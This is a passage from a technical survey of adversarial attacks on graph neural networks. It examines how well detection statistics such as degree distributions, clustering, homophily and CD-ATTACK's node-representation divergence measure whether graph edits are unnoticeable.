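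A degree-preserving swap deletes two edges and reconnects their four endpoints so that each keeps its number of neighbours, as in edit S. Since no degree changes, no test on degrees can detect a swap. A classical result in graph theory shows that a sequence of such swaps can turn any graph without repeated edges or self-links into any other such graph with the same degree at each node. Without a budget, an attacker could therefore rewire the whole graph and still pass the test. Detecting swaps requires a statistic that depends on which nodes are linked to each other, such as the number of triangles.

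In a direct attack, every edit has to touch the target, which rules out a full swap. The attacker can still keep the degree distribution unchanged, for example by deleting the target's link to a node with five neighbours and linking the target to a node with four. Those two nodes exchange degrees, and the target keeps its own. Each replacement takes two edits. In their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues allowed two more edits than the target had neighbours, enough to replace half of the neighbours plus one in this way, if nodes with suitable degrees exist.

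The allowed change in S grows only with the square root of n, whereas a budget of 5 per cent grows in proportion to the number of edges. With n = S = 100,000, the attacker can add 63 edges between nodes of degree 4, about ten times as many as in the earlier example, although the graph is a hundred times as large. The test is therefore relatively stricter on large graphs for an attacker who only adds edges of one kind, but an attacker who balances the edits can avoid this limit on a graph of any size.

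### Attacks with and without the test

Nettack remained highly effective with the test in place. Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack as a poisoning attack and measured the share of targets that the models still classified correctly. Under direct attack, the share for a GCN fell from 90 to 1 per cent on Cora-ML, from 88 to 2 per cent on the citation network Citeseer and from 93 to 6 per cent on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. Under influencer attacks through five of the target's neighbours, it fell to 67, 62 and 86 per cent respectively.

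The researchers also ran Nettack without its constraints and compared the surrogate model's loss. The constrained attack still succeeded, and they concluded that the constraints do not hinder it. The comparison does not isolate the degree test, because the unconstrained version also dropped the node-feature rule, which lets the attacker add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur with the words already there. A separate plot shows that without the constraints, Λ kept rising as the number of edits grew, so the test did exclude graphs that Nettack would otherwise have produced.

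Metattack provides a cleaner comparison. Zügner and Günnemann enforced the degree test in all their main experiments. With 5 per cent of the edges edited, the strongest version of the attack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent on Cora-ML, from 28.5 to 34.6 per cent on Citeseer and from 6.4 to 22.5 per cent on PolBlogs. They then repeated the attack on Citeseer without the degree test, keeping the rule against isolating nodes, and the GCN's accuracy was much the same. This comparison covers only one graph and one model, and it provides little evidence about graphs with a very different degree distribution.

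Random edits under the same conditions did much less harm. A baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to delete edges within classes and insert edges between classes raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 18.0 per cent. Metattack's advantage must come from its choice of edges, and the degree test evidently allowed enough harmful edits.

The edits that Metattack made on Cora-ML help to explain why. About 80 per cent were insertions, so the number of edges rose noticeably, yet the edited graphs still passed the test. This is possible only if the edits' effects on the average log degree largely cancelled out, as in the set of 210 edits above. Zügner and Günnemann observed a slight tendency to connect low-degree nodes, which would have this effect, but they did not investigate whether the test caused it.

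### Two samples that are nearly the same

The p-value of 0.95 has its stated meaning only if the two lists of degrees are independent samples. They are far from independent, because the edited graph is a copy of the original in which each edit changes two degrees. In the example with 1,000 counted nodes, adding six edges leaves 988 degrees unchanged.

Two independent samples of 1,000 degrees from a power law with exponent 2 would typically differ in S by about 45. Only about one such pair in twenty would fall within 2.8 of each other, which is where the figure of 95 per cent comes from. An untouched copy of a graph always passes, with Λ = 0. In practice, the rate of false alarms depends on how much the graph changes for ordinary reasons between two inspections. If seven genuine new citations appeared between papers with four links each, the new graph would fail. Estimating how often this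 happens requires a model of how the network grows, which the test does not include.

The argument about type II errors is also weak, because a stricter cutoff catches more manipulated graphs only if the manipulation changes S/n. Degree-preserving swaps leave S/n unchanged, so the test misses them at any cutoff above zero. It is more accurate to treat 0.004 as the radius of a region around the original graph, measured in average log degree, than as a statement about probability. The radius may still be useful, but the χ² distribution does not justify this particular value.

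Switching to another two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, would not solve the problem. That test compares the cumulative shares in two samples and does not assume a power law. However, *Comparison of two distributions*, a section of an online statistics text, explains that its standard p-values require independent observations from a continuous distribution without ties. Degrees are whole numbers with many ties, and the two samples are not independent because most nodes have the same degree in both graphs.

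It is also unclear who would run the test. An observer with the original edge list does not need it. It would be useful to someone who kept only n and S from an earlier inspection, or who has the degrees of a comparable network. In the second case the samples really would be independent, but the test should then compare the edited graph with that other network, which Nettack does not do.

### Whether degrees follow a power law

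Zügner and colleagues say only that degree distributions often resemble a power law. Network scientists have disputed for years whether they do. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, fitted power laws and other distributions to nearly a thousand biological, technological, transport and social networks. They found strong evidence for a power law in only a small minority. For most networks, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve, fitted as well or better.

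Other network scientists objected that this standard was too strict for real data. In *Scale-free networks well done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2019) defined a power law by how the tail of the distribution behaves and allowed the rest to deviate from a pure curve. They found that power-law networks are much less rare under that definition. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) argued that much of the controversy would disappear if researchers adjusted their terminology.

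The reply helps Nettack's test only a little, because the test fits a pure power law to every node above a fixed minimum degree. With the minimum at 2, as in GreatX, the fit covers far more than the tail. The approximation in step 2 is also less accurate at low degrees. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) derived it in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* and recommended it for minimum values of about six and above. With a minimum of 2, it gives an estimate of about 2.37 when the true exponent is 2.5. The same bias affects both graphs, so most of it cancels when they are compared.

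A poor fit matters less here than it would in a study of how networks form, because Λ still measures the change in the average log degree even when the degrees don't follow a power law. But a poor fit lets the attacker change other features of the distribution undetected, since the power-law test depends only on that average. A test based on a log-normal curve, whose two parameters are the average and the spread of the log degrees, could also detect a change in spread.

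### Whether to use the budget alone

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, decided against the degree test. They built adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, against seven well-known defences and limited them only by the number of edited edges. On average, their measure of robustness came out about 40 per cent lower than under attacks that ignored the defence. They gave three reasons for leaving the test out:

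- The degree distribution is only one, arbitrarily chosen, property by which someone could tell two graphs apart.
- It describes the whole graph, and its relation to the class labels of individual nodes is unclear.
- The Metattack experiment had shown that it barely weakens an attack.

They consider the test equivalent to an extra, weak defence. They add that most of the work they compare with, including the papers on all seven defences, also constrains attacks only with a budget.

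The point about labels is decisive if the constraint is supposed to keep the correct label unchanged, which Mujkanovic and colleagues consider the usual purpose of unnoticeability. An attacker can replace half of a paper's citations with citations to another field without changing the degree distribution, and adding seven harmless links between papers in the same field can fail the test. But Zügner and colleagues introduced the test to keep attacks hidden, which does not require it to account for labels. The objection for that purpose is that the test checks only the degree distribution, and the cancelling edits in the table show that it misses some changes even to that.

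On the third reason, the two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. Zügner and Günnemann argue that attackers should always respect the constraint, because it makes the attack less noticeable and barely weakens it. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that a constraint that barely weakens the attack is hardly worth imposing in a study of robustness. Both can be right, since the constraint helps an attacker avoid an observer who has a record of the original degrees, while a researcher who wants to know how much damage is possible learns little from adding it.

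Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that when a defence filters out suspicious edges, an attacker who knows the filter can search only among edges that pass it. It took them about half an hour to get a first working attack on one such defence, which removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Nettack and Metattack treat the degree test the same way, since they discard every candidate edit that would fail it before choosing one. Their edited graphs therefore always pass the test, which is no evidence that a different check would miss them.

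It is still reasonable to use the test alongside a budget. It takes constant time per candidate edge, needs no training and excludes crude attacks, such as adding hundreds of edges between nodes of average degree. Without it, Nettack's edits moved the degree distribution steadily further from the original, so an observer with only summary statistics could eventually have noticed. Using the test also keeps new results comparable with those of Nettack and Metattack, if researchers report the minimum degree and the version of the likelihood they used.

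## Tests on clustering, homophily and degree mixing

Nettack's test reduces a graph's degrees to one average, so edits can pass if their effects on that average cancel out, and swaps that preserve every node's degree always pass. Later studies compare whole distributions. They also use statistics that depend on which nodes are linked, such as clustering (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other), homophily (how alike linked nodes are) and degree mixing (whether nodes with many neighbours tend to link to one another).

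### The largest gap between two distributions

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works with any statistic that gives each node a number. Let F(x) be the share of nodes in the original graph whose number is at most x, and F′(x) the same share in the edited graph. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D=\max_x\,|F(x)-F'(x)|$$

The usual critical value of D is 1.92/√N, which two large independent samples of N values from the same continuous distribution exceed about 5 per cent of the time. In a graph of 2,000 nodes it is 0.043, which corresponds to 85 nodes.

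This test detects some edits that Nettack's test misses. The 210 edits that passed Nettack's test gave a fifth neighbour to 320 nodes that had four. If that graph has 2,000 nodes, D is 0.16, far above the critical gap. But the edits that took one node from two neighbours to 33 pass easily, with a D of 0.012, because the KS statistic depends on how many nodes cross a value, not how far they move.

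### Structack and the clustering test

The local clustering coefficient of a node v is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked:

$$c_v=\frac{2t_v}{d_v(d_v-1)}$$

Here t_v is the number of edges among v's neighbours, and d_v is the degree of v. Nodes with fewer than two neighbours have no pairs of neighbours, and researchers usually set their clustering coefficient to 0.

Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) ran the KS test on degrees and clustering coefficients. They call an attack unnoticeable if neither test finds a difference at the 5 per cent level. Their attack, Structack, uses only the graph's edges and needs no features, labels or access to the model. To add Δ edges, it selects the 2Δ least central nodes, for example those with the lowest degree, and joins them in pairs that are far apart or otherwise dissimilar. Low-degree nodes help the attacker because a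 GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links.

With 5 per cent more edges, the seven best variants of Structack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.4 per cent to between 78.4 and 79.0 per cent. Random edges lowered it to 80.6 per cent. PGD, which follows the gradient of the attacked model and also uses features and labels, lowered it to 75.2 per cent.

Hussain and colleagues then tried 13 attack rates from 0.1 to 20 per cent and recorded the highest rate at which each attack passed both tests. The last row of the table is a calculation from the KS formula. It assumes every node Structack selects has one neighbour and gains a second.

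| Highest attack rate that passes (%) | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Random edges | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Metattack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | did not finish |
| Structack, nodes chosen by degree | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Calculated limit for Structack | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

On all five graphs, Structack's result is the highest rate tried that does not exceed the calculated limit, so the degree test alone can account for these results. On this version of Cora, with 2,485 nodes, at most 95 nodes can move from one neighbour to two before the test rejects, which allows 47 new edges. The clustering test does not lower this limit, because a node that gains a second neighbour unconnected to its first has a clustering coefficient of 0 both before and after. This would also explain why the researchers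 found that Structack's choice of nodes affected noticeability more than how it paired them.

The accuracy figures come from a much higher attack rate than Structack could use undetected. Structack added 253 edges to Cora in the accuracy experiment but passed the tests only when it added 38 or fewer. PGD passed both tests at the 5 per cent rate and did more damage, although it needs information that Structack does not.

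### Homophily and degree mixing

The simplest measure of homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. An observer can compute it only with the labels, which attackers and defenders rarely have for every node. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, therefore use features. With X_u as the feature row of node u and N(u) as its set of neighbours, they define

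$$h_u=\cos(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the combined features of the neighbours point in the same direction as the node's own, 0 if the two are orthogonal and negative if they point in opposing directions. Chen and colleagues require the distance between the original and edited distributions of h to stay below a limit, but do not specify which distance to use; the KS statistic is one option.

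Degree mixing is usually measured by the assortativity coefficient r, the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{u,v}A_{uv}(d_u-\mu)(d_v-\mu)}{\sum_u d_u(d_u-\mu)^2},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_u d_u^2}{\sum_u d_u}$$

The degree assortativity coefficient is positive if high-degree nodes tend to link to each other and negative if they tend to link to low-degree nodes. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), who introduced the SGA attack in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, proposed measuring an attack's effect on the graph by the change in this coefficient.

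The next table applies these measures to the six-node graph. For node homophily, it assumes that each node's features simply encode its class.

| Measure | Original | B (bridge) | T (triangle edge) | S (swap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS gap in degrees | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| KS gap in clustering | – | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| KS gap in node homophily | – | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Share of same-class edges | 6/7 | 1 | 5/6 | 4/7 |
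| Assortativity r | −1/6 | undefined | −1/2 | −1/6 |

S changes neither degree-based measure, because it keeps every degree and each node that loses a neighbour gains one of equal degree. But it destroys both triangles, so every clustering coefficient falls to 0 and the KS gap reaches its maximum. T ranks above B on clustering and below it on node homophily. B makes r undefined, because all six nodes then have the same degree.

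B also raises homophily because it deletes the only edge between the classes. The KS gap has no sign, so it is the same for a rise as for an equivalent fall, although a defender looking for links between unlike nodes would find fewer of them after B. With only six nodes in each graph, D must reach 5/6 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. By that standard, the only failure across the three KS tests is S on clustering.

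### A homophily penalty for injected nodes

A GCN averages over each node's neighbours, which helps most when neighbours tend to belong to the same class, a property called homophily. Attackers can therefore make the average less useful by adding edges between unlike nodes. Hussain and colleagues added edges between pairs of nodes at increasing distances in five graphs and found that links between more distant nodes generally lowered accuracy more. Distant nodes are more likely to belong to different communities and therefore to different classes. A defence can delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features before the model averages over neighbours, which is roughly how GNNGuard works.

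Chen and colleagues studied this contest for node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes and links them to existing ones. The attacker may choose the new nodes' features within the range found in the original graph. The number of new nodes and the degree of each are limited.

For a linear GNN with no defence, the best injection attack provably does at least as much harm as the best edit attack, without needing a larger budget. For every false edge u–v, the attacker can instead inject a node linked to both u and v, with features chosen to have the same effect on u's prediction. Changing those features further can increase the harm.

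But these changes also make the new node less and less similar to its target. A defender can then remove the injected edges by deleting every edge whose endpoints have a similarity below a modest threshold, though some false edges between existing nodes survive. The proof of this second result assumes that features encode the class exactly, which real features do not.

A strict homophily limit proved impractical for injection, because discarding every connection that violated it could discard all the injected edges. Chen and colleagues instead reward homophily in the attacker's objective:

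$$\max_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L(\hat G)+\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{new}}}h_u$$

V_new is the set of injected nodes, and λ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for similarity. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). They tested attacks with and without it on six graphs against 38 defence models whose details the attacker did not know. The table gives accuracy on Cora for the most accurate model in each group. TDGIA is an existing injection attack, and AGIA is one of their own.

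| Attack | Defences that prune unlike edges | All robust models | Robust models with further hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.74 | 86.00 | 87.29 |
| TDGIA | 83.44 | 83.44 | 85.72 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 56.95 | 73.38 | 79.45 |
| AGIA | 83.44 | 83.44 | 85.78 |
| AGIA with HAO | 47.24 | 61.59 | 75.25 |

Under these attacks, the pruning defences did worse on Cora than a model that ignores edges, which scores 61.75 per cent. Further hardening, by normalising layers or training on perturbed features, kept accuracy well above these levels. The effect of HAO was smaller on other datasets. On Citeseer, adding it to a simple attack with randomly placed links lowered the accuracy of the best pruning defence from 74.70 to 69.05 per cent, still above the 65.55 per cent of a model without edges.

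HAO also makes the attack less damaging to an undefended GCN as λ grows, whereas Nettack's degree test barely affected the damage in the published comparison. HAO is better understood as an adaptation to a family of defences. Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they propose using pruning defences to check whether an attack preserves homophily. But success against such a defence then counts both as damage and as proof of stealth. The objective also rewards high values of h at the injected nodes without limiting how far the distribution of h may move.

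These results do not transfer directly to edge edits, because an attacker who only edits edges has to use existing nodes with their existing features. Chen and colleagues found that such attacks disturbed homophily relatively little. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested a related case, in which the injected nodes were real users from other graphs. Without any penalty, homophily did not shift significantly lower, and for some models it rose with the budget. No attacked test graph fell below the lowest homophily score among the training graphs, so a simple cutoff would not have exposed the attack.

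### What recent papers enforce and what they only report

An attack can constrain a statistic while searching for edits, or its designers can measure the statistic afterwards. Papers present both as evidence of stealthiness.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked GNNs that train on several machines at once. Their attack, Disttack, corrupts one machine's share of the data by deleting edges and changing features. Its objective penalises changes in homophily, although the printed algorithm does not list the penalty's weight among its inputs. As evidence of stealth, they plot the homophily distribution, which stays close to the original under Disttack but shifts under Metattack and SGA. This comparison favours Disttack, because neither of the other attacks is designed to preserve homophily.

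The measure itself is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues replace the cosine with

$$h_i=\lVert(a_i,X_i)\rVert_2$$

where a_i is a weighted sum of the neighbours' features. If the bracket joins the two vectors, the result depends only on their lengths. If it stands for their inner product, opposite vectors score as high as identical ones. On either reading, the formula loses the difference between a node that resembles its neighbours and one that is their opposite.

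IMDGA, an attack on graphs whose nodes carry text, relies on small budgets. It replaces words first, then deletes a few edges if the new words do not change the prediction. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) plots homophily and degrees before and after the attack and describes the overall structure as "statistically indistinguishable from the original". It supports this by noting that the average change in degree is 2|ΔE|/|V|, where |ΔE| is the number of deleted edges and |V| the number of nodes. This formula holds for any set of deletions, so it adds no constraint beyond the edge budget.

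Without the deletions, however, the attack's success rate on Cora fell from 91.8 to 66.1 per cent. Fan and colleagues also derive an approximate bound on how much one deletion changes a node's homophily. The bound is largest when both endpoints have few neighbours, and IMDGA's rule for choosing which edges to delete favours low-degree nodes. Large changes at these nodes can be hard to see in a plot of the whole graph, where thousands of other nodes are unchanged.

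*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) criticises homophily as a "proxy metric" and instead trains a generator to inject realistic nodes. One term in the generator's loss compares a new node's features with those of real nodes near the target. As printed, before smoothing for training, this term is the squared distance to the closest of these real nodes, so it is zero for a new node that copies any one of them. As evidence of stealth, the paper reports nearly the same quantity, the distance from injected nodes to the closest original node.

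JANUS offers a more independent check by applying an outlier detector to the injected nodes on one dataset. The detector scored 0.48 for JANUS and 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nodes that resemble their neighbours enough to help against pruning can evidently still have unusual features. The same paper partly confirms the benefit of HAO, which raised TDGIA's misclassification rate against GNNGuard from 45.8 to 49.6 per cent on Citeseer and from 80.5 to 90.9 per cent on a network of products.

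| Attack | Built into the search | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Structack | edge budget | KS tests on degrees and clustering |
| HAO | limits on new nodes and their degrees; reward for homophily | homophily plots; accuracy of pruning defences |
| Disttack | penalty on change in homophily | homophily plots |
| IMDGA | limits on changed words and deleted edges | plots of degrees and homophily |
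| JANUS | limits on new nodes and edges; penalties on unrealistic features and structure | distances between features; outlier detection |

Unlike Nettack, none of the five attacks discards a candidate edit because it changes a graph statistic too much. A penalty allows any change in the statistic if the edit does enough extra damage, so the final change has to be measured. A plot of that change doesn't give readers a number to compare with other papers.

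### Choosing statistics and interpreting a pass

In the six-node graph, S is the least noticeable edit when the observer checks degrees but the most noticeable when the observer checks clustering. A researcher who chooses the statistic after designing the attack can therefore easily pick a favourable one. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only two distributions and that others might give different results.

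Adding more tests can raise the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, an observer would raise a false alarm about 40 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. The standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, but this makes each test more lenient. On Hussain and colleagues' version of Cora, the number of nodes that may cross any one value of a statistic would rise from 95 to 122, giving more room to an attacker who concentrates on one statistic. Clustering, homophily and degrees also depend on one another, so the true false-alarm rate is hard to calculate.

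A more basic objection is that failing to find a difference is not evidence of similarity. The critical gap shrinks as the graph grows, from 0.19 with 100 nodes to 0.002 with a million. Cutting the only bridge in the six-node graph passes every KS test in the table because six values are too few for the tests to detect most differences. On Cora, a much larger graph, a direct attack with five edits changes the degrees of at most six nodes, so it can never fail the degree test, even if it replaces all of the target's neighbours.

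The usual remedy in statistics is an equivalence test, which sets a tolerance in advance and requires evidence that the difference is smaller than that tolerance. Here the researcher has both complete graphs and can compute D exactly, so no test is needed. Papers could report D and compare it with a stated tolerance. This would also avoid assuming that the samples are independent, which is false here, as it is for Nettack's test.

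The tolerance would still need a justification, and the network's own history is probably the best source for one. Hussain and colleagues suggest using models of network growth or datasets that record when each edge appeared. With such data, a researcher could measure how much degrees, clustering and homophily change in an ordinary month and require an attack to stay within that range.

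## CD-ATTACK's divergence between node representations

Statistics such as the degree distribution pool all the nodes of a graph, so changes at different nodes can cancel out or be hidden among thousands of unchanged values. In *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared each node with itself. They computed a vector for each node in the original and edited graphs, measured the difference between its two vectors, and summed the differences over all nodes. They designed their attack, CD-ATTACK, to keep this sum low while searching for harmful edits.

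### Hiding people from community detection

Community detection divides a graph into groups of nodes with many edges inside each group and few between groups, usually without labels. A payment company might use it to find money launderers. If investigators identify one launderer, everyone else in the same community comes under suspicion. CD-ATTACK edits edges so that a chosen set of people end up in different communities. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack could also be used to protect personal privacy on social networks.

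An attacker on a social network gets no feedback from the real algorithm, which the company runs in the background for purposes such as advertising. CD-ATTACK therefore trains a surrogate. A two-layer GCN computes a vector of 16 numbers for each node, and a small network converts the vector into probabilities for K communities. Training minimises the normalized cut,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{cut}(V_k)}{\text{vol}(V_k)}$$

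where cut(V_k) is the number of edges leaving community k and vol(V_k) is the sum of its members' degrees. An added penalty discourages the surrogate from spreading a node over several communities.

In the six-node graph with K = 2, the best division is into the two triangles, with a normalized cut of 1/7. It remains the best after B and after T. After S, its normalized cut rises to 3/7 (0.43), and the lowest value is 0.35, reached by separating either nodes 2 and 6 or nodes 1 and 5 from the other four. S is therefore the only one of the three edits that keeps nodes 1 and 2 out of the same community.

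### The case against budgets and power laws

Li and colleagues call a limit on the number of edits "helpful but far from sufficient". They also reject Nettack's condition on the degree distribution as neither necessary nor sufficient, because power laws are rare in real networks. Other network scientists dispute that finding.

The rarity of power-law networks supports only the half of that claim that says the condition is unnecessary, since an attacker need not preserve a power law that the network never followed. The condition is insufficient because it misses edge swaps that preserve node degrees. Li and colleagues report no experiment in which an observer notices an attack that stays within its budget. The contrast between B and T, which use the same budget, better supports their view of budgets.

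### Comparing each node with itself

Edge edits leave the nodes in place, so the attacker knows that node 17 of the edited graph is node 17 of the original. The comparison depends on this correspondence. Without node labels, anyone comparing the two graphs would first have to match their nodes, and six nodes can be matched in 720 ways.

The perturbation loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{perturb}}=\sum_{v}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{ENC}(v\mid G)\,\|\,\mathrm{ENC}(v\mid\hat G)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

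where ENC is the encoder, the model that computes a node's vector. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are common under P. It is asymmetric. From (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. If Q gives no probability at all to something that can happen under P, it is infinite.

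Li and colleagues propose two encoders. The first captures local proximity, meaning that a node counts as unchanged if its neighbours are similar in both graphs. It is the GCN inside the surrogate:

$$H_{\text{local}}=\hat A\,\sigma(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}$$

An edit can affect only nodes within two steps of one of its endpoints.

The second encoder captures global proximity, meaning that a node counts as unchanged if its relations with all other nodes are similar. It uses Personalized PageRank, the random walk with restarts that also appears in robustness certificates. For a walk that starts at s and restarts with probability α, the scores π_s satisfy

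$$\pi_s=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s\hat A$$

The scores for all starting nodes form a matrix Π, and the encoder is softmax(ΠXW). An edit can change the vector of any node with a path to the edited edge. Li and colleagues point out that this encoder can replace the GCN in the surrogate, so the attacker doesn't need to train a separate model for the surrogate.

### Three edits under two encoders

A simplified encoder without features or learned weights shows what the sum measures. Each node's vector gives equal weight to the node itself and to each of its neighbours. In the original six-node graph, node 1's vector has weights of ⅓ on nodes 1, 2 and 3. T deletes the edge 1–2, which leaves weights of ½ on nodes 1 and 3 and none on node 2. The KL divergence from the original vector to the edited one then includes ⅓ log(⅓/0), which is infinite. The same happens with B and S, because each deletes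 at least one edge.

If an attack only inserted edges, the divergence would be finite. A new edge at a node with d neighbours adds log((d + 2)/(d + 1)) to it, which is 0.29 for a node with two neighbours and 0.01 for a node with a hundred. In this respect the divergence improves on an edit count, which treats both insertions alike.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

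$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is symmetric, and with natural logarithms it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69) for a single node. The table gives sums over all six nodes.

| Measure | B (bridge) | T (triangle edge) | S (swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, original to edited, equal weights | infinite | infinite | infinite |
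| KL, edited to original, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.81 | infinite |
| JS, equal weights | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| JS, Personalized PageRank | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, T has a higher JS score than B because nodes 1 and 2 each lose one of two neighbours under T, while nodes 3 and 4 each lose one of three under B. S has by far the highest score, even though it passes any test on degrees.

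The last row uses a random walker that restarts with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put or moves to a neighbour, each with the same probability. B has the highest score instead of the lowest. In the original graph, a walker that starts at node 1 spends about a quarter of its time in the other triangle, but after B it can never get there. T has little effect, because nodes 1 and 2 are still two steps apart. A walker that restarts more often stays closer to its starting node, so the scores also depend on the restart probability.

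### Which vectors are probabilities

The KL divergence requires probability distributions, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. The global encoder ends with a softmax, so its outputs meet this requirement. The local encoder, as printed, has no softmax and can output any numbers. If an entry changes from 0.5 to −0.2, the logarithm of the ratio is undefined. Even positive entries can give nonsensical results if they don't sum to one. For example, the formula puts the distance from (1, 1) to (2, 2) at −1.39, so an attacker would lower the penalty by making this change.

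Applying a softmax to the local vectors would repair the formula, because every probability would then be positive and the infinite values in the table could not occur. But the softmax also removes any change that raises or lowers all 16 numbers by the same amount. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (5, 6) give the same two probabilities, so an edit that turned one into the other would have zero divergence. Anyone who wants to reuse the loss can check how the published code, *CD ATTACK*, handles this step.

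### From a limit to a penalty

Li and colleagues state the attack as a problem with a hard limit, under which the difference between the two graphs must stay below a threshold ε. Their algorithm has no such threshold. It starts from a surrogate trained on the original graph and repeats these steps:

1. A generator network scores every existing edge and samples the edges to keep. On large graphs it deletes Δ edges and inserts none. On small graphs it deletes Δ/2 edges and uses a second set of scores to choose Δ/2 new ones.
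2. The surrogate trains on both the original and the edited graph.
3. The surrogate's output gives the perturbation loss and a hiding score, 𝓛_hide, which is the smallest KL divergence between the community probabilities of any two targets.
4. The generator adjusts its scores to make the edits it has just sampled more or less likely.

Sampling whole edges interrupts the gradient, so the two quantities from step 3 act as a reward, as in reinforcement learning. The generator minimises

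$$\mathcal L_g=\mathcal L_{\text{prior}}+\big(\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{hide}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{perturb}}\big)\Big(\sum_{\text{kept}}\log\Theta_{ij}+\sum_{\text{inserted}}\log\Psi_{ij}\Big)$$

where Θ and Ψ are the scores for keeping and inserting an edge, and 𝓛_prior regularises the generator. The weight λ₁ is negative, so edits that separate the targets well become more likely. With a positive λ₂, edits that change many vectors become less likely.

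The perturbation loss is a penalty, so an edit can have any perturbation loss if it hides the targets well enough. The paper gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, so readers can't tell how much hiding the attacker would give up to lower this loss. The algorithm enforces only a budget of 10 edits, the kind of constraint that Li and colleagues consider insufficient.

The two goals also conflict, because the surrogate computes communities from the same vectors that the loss compares. If no vector changed, no community assignment would either, and the attack would fail against the surrogate. The penalty can therefore only discourage changes beyond those needed for hiding.

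### How well the targets were hidden

Li and colleagues tested CD-ATTACK on two networks of co-authors from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and two networks of transactions between anonymous users, supplied by the company Tencent. They found ten communities in each graph with a standard algorithm, then chose from each community the five members with the most neighbours and five random members, giving 100 targets per graph.

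They used two scores from earlier work on hiding in social networks. In both formulas, C⁺ is the set of targets and N the number of nodes:

$$M_1=\frac{(\text{communities that contain a target})-1}{(K-1)\times(\text{most targets in one community})}$$

$$M_2=\frac{\text{non-targets who share a community with a target}}{N-|C^+|}$$

M1 is high if the targets are spread evenly over many communities, and M2 is high if they are mixed in with many other people. Ten targets split evenly between two of ten communities have an M1 of 2.2 per cent.

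The three baselines choose edges by simple rules. RTA picks random nodes, deleting an edge to the target set if one exists and adding one if not. DICE deletes edges at the targets and then connects the targets to the rest of the graph. MBA deletes edges inside communities and adds edges between them. The table gives M1 and M2 as percentages, averaged over five runs on the surrogate model.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | RTA | DICE | MBA | CD-ATTACK |
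|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-medium | 5,304 | 28,464 | 6.55 / 42.22 | 6.35 / 41.44 | 7.33 / 44.88 | 13.72 / 52.00 |
| Finance-medium | 5,206 | 5,494 | 2.53 / 42.66 | 3.25 / 53.55 | 2.80 / 52.00 | 3.32 / 63.00 |
| DBLP-large | 20,814 | 119,854 | 6.25 / 44.66 | 6.91 / 50.77 | 7.04 / 53.67 | 8.11 / 57.62 |
| Finance-large | 20,121 | 23,732 | 1.74 / 55.11 | 3.66 / 72.11 | 3.08 / 72.11 | 4.14 / 87.33 |

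CD-ATTACK has the highest scores on all four graphs, but its lead in M1 on Finance-medium is tiny, and the paper gives no standard deviations. When Li and colleagues varied the budget on DBLP-medium from 2 to 20 edits, both scores rose quickly up to about 10 edits and then levelled off.

The M1 of 13.72 per cent cannot be the score for all 100 targets as one set. With ten communities, at least one must contain ten or more targets, so M1 can be at most 10 per cent. Li and colleagues probably scored smaller groups, such as the ten targets from each community, and averaged the results. If so, it is unclear whether the budget of 10 edits applies to each group or to all 100 targets.

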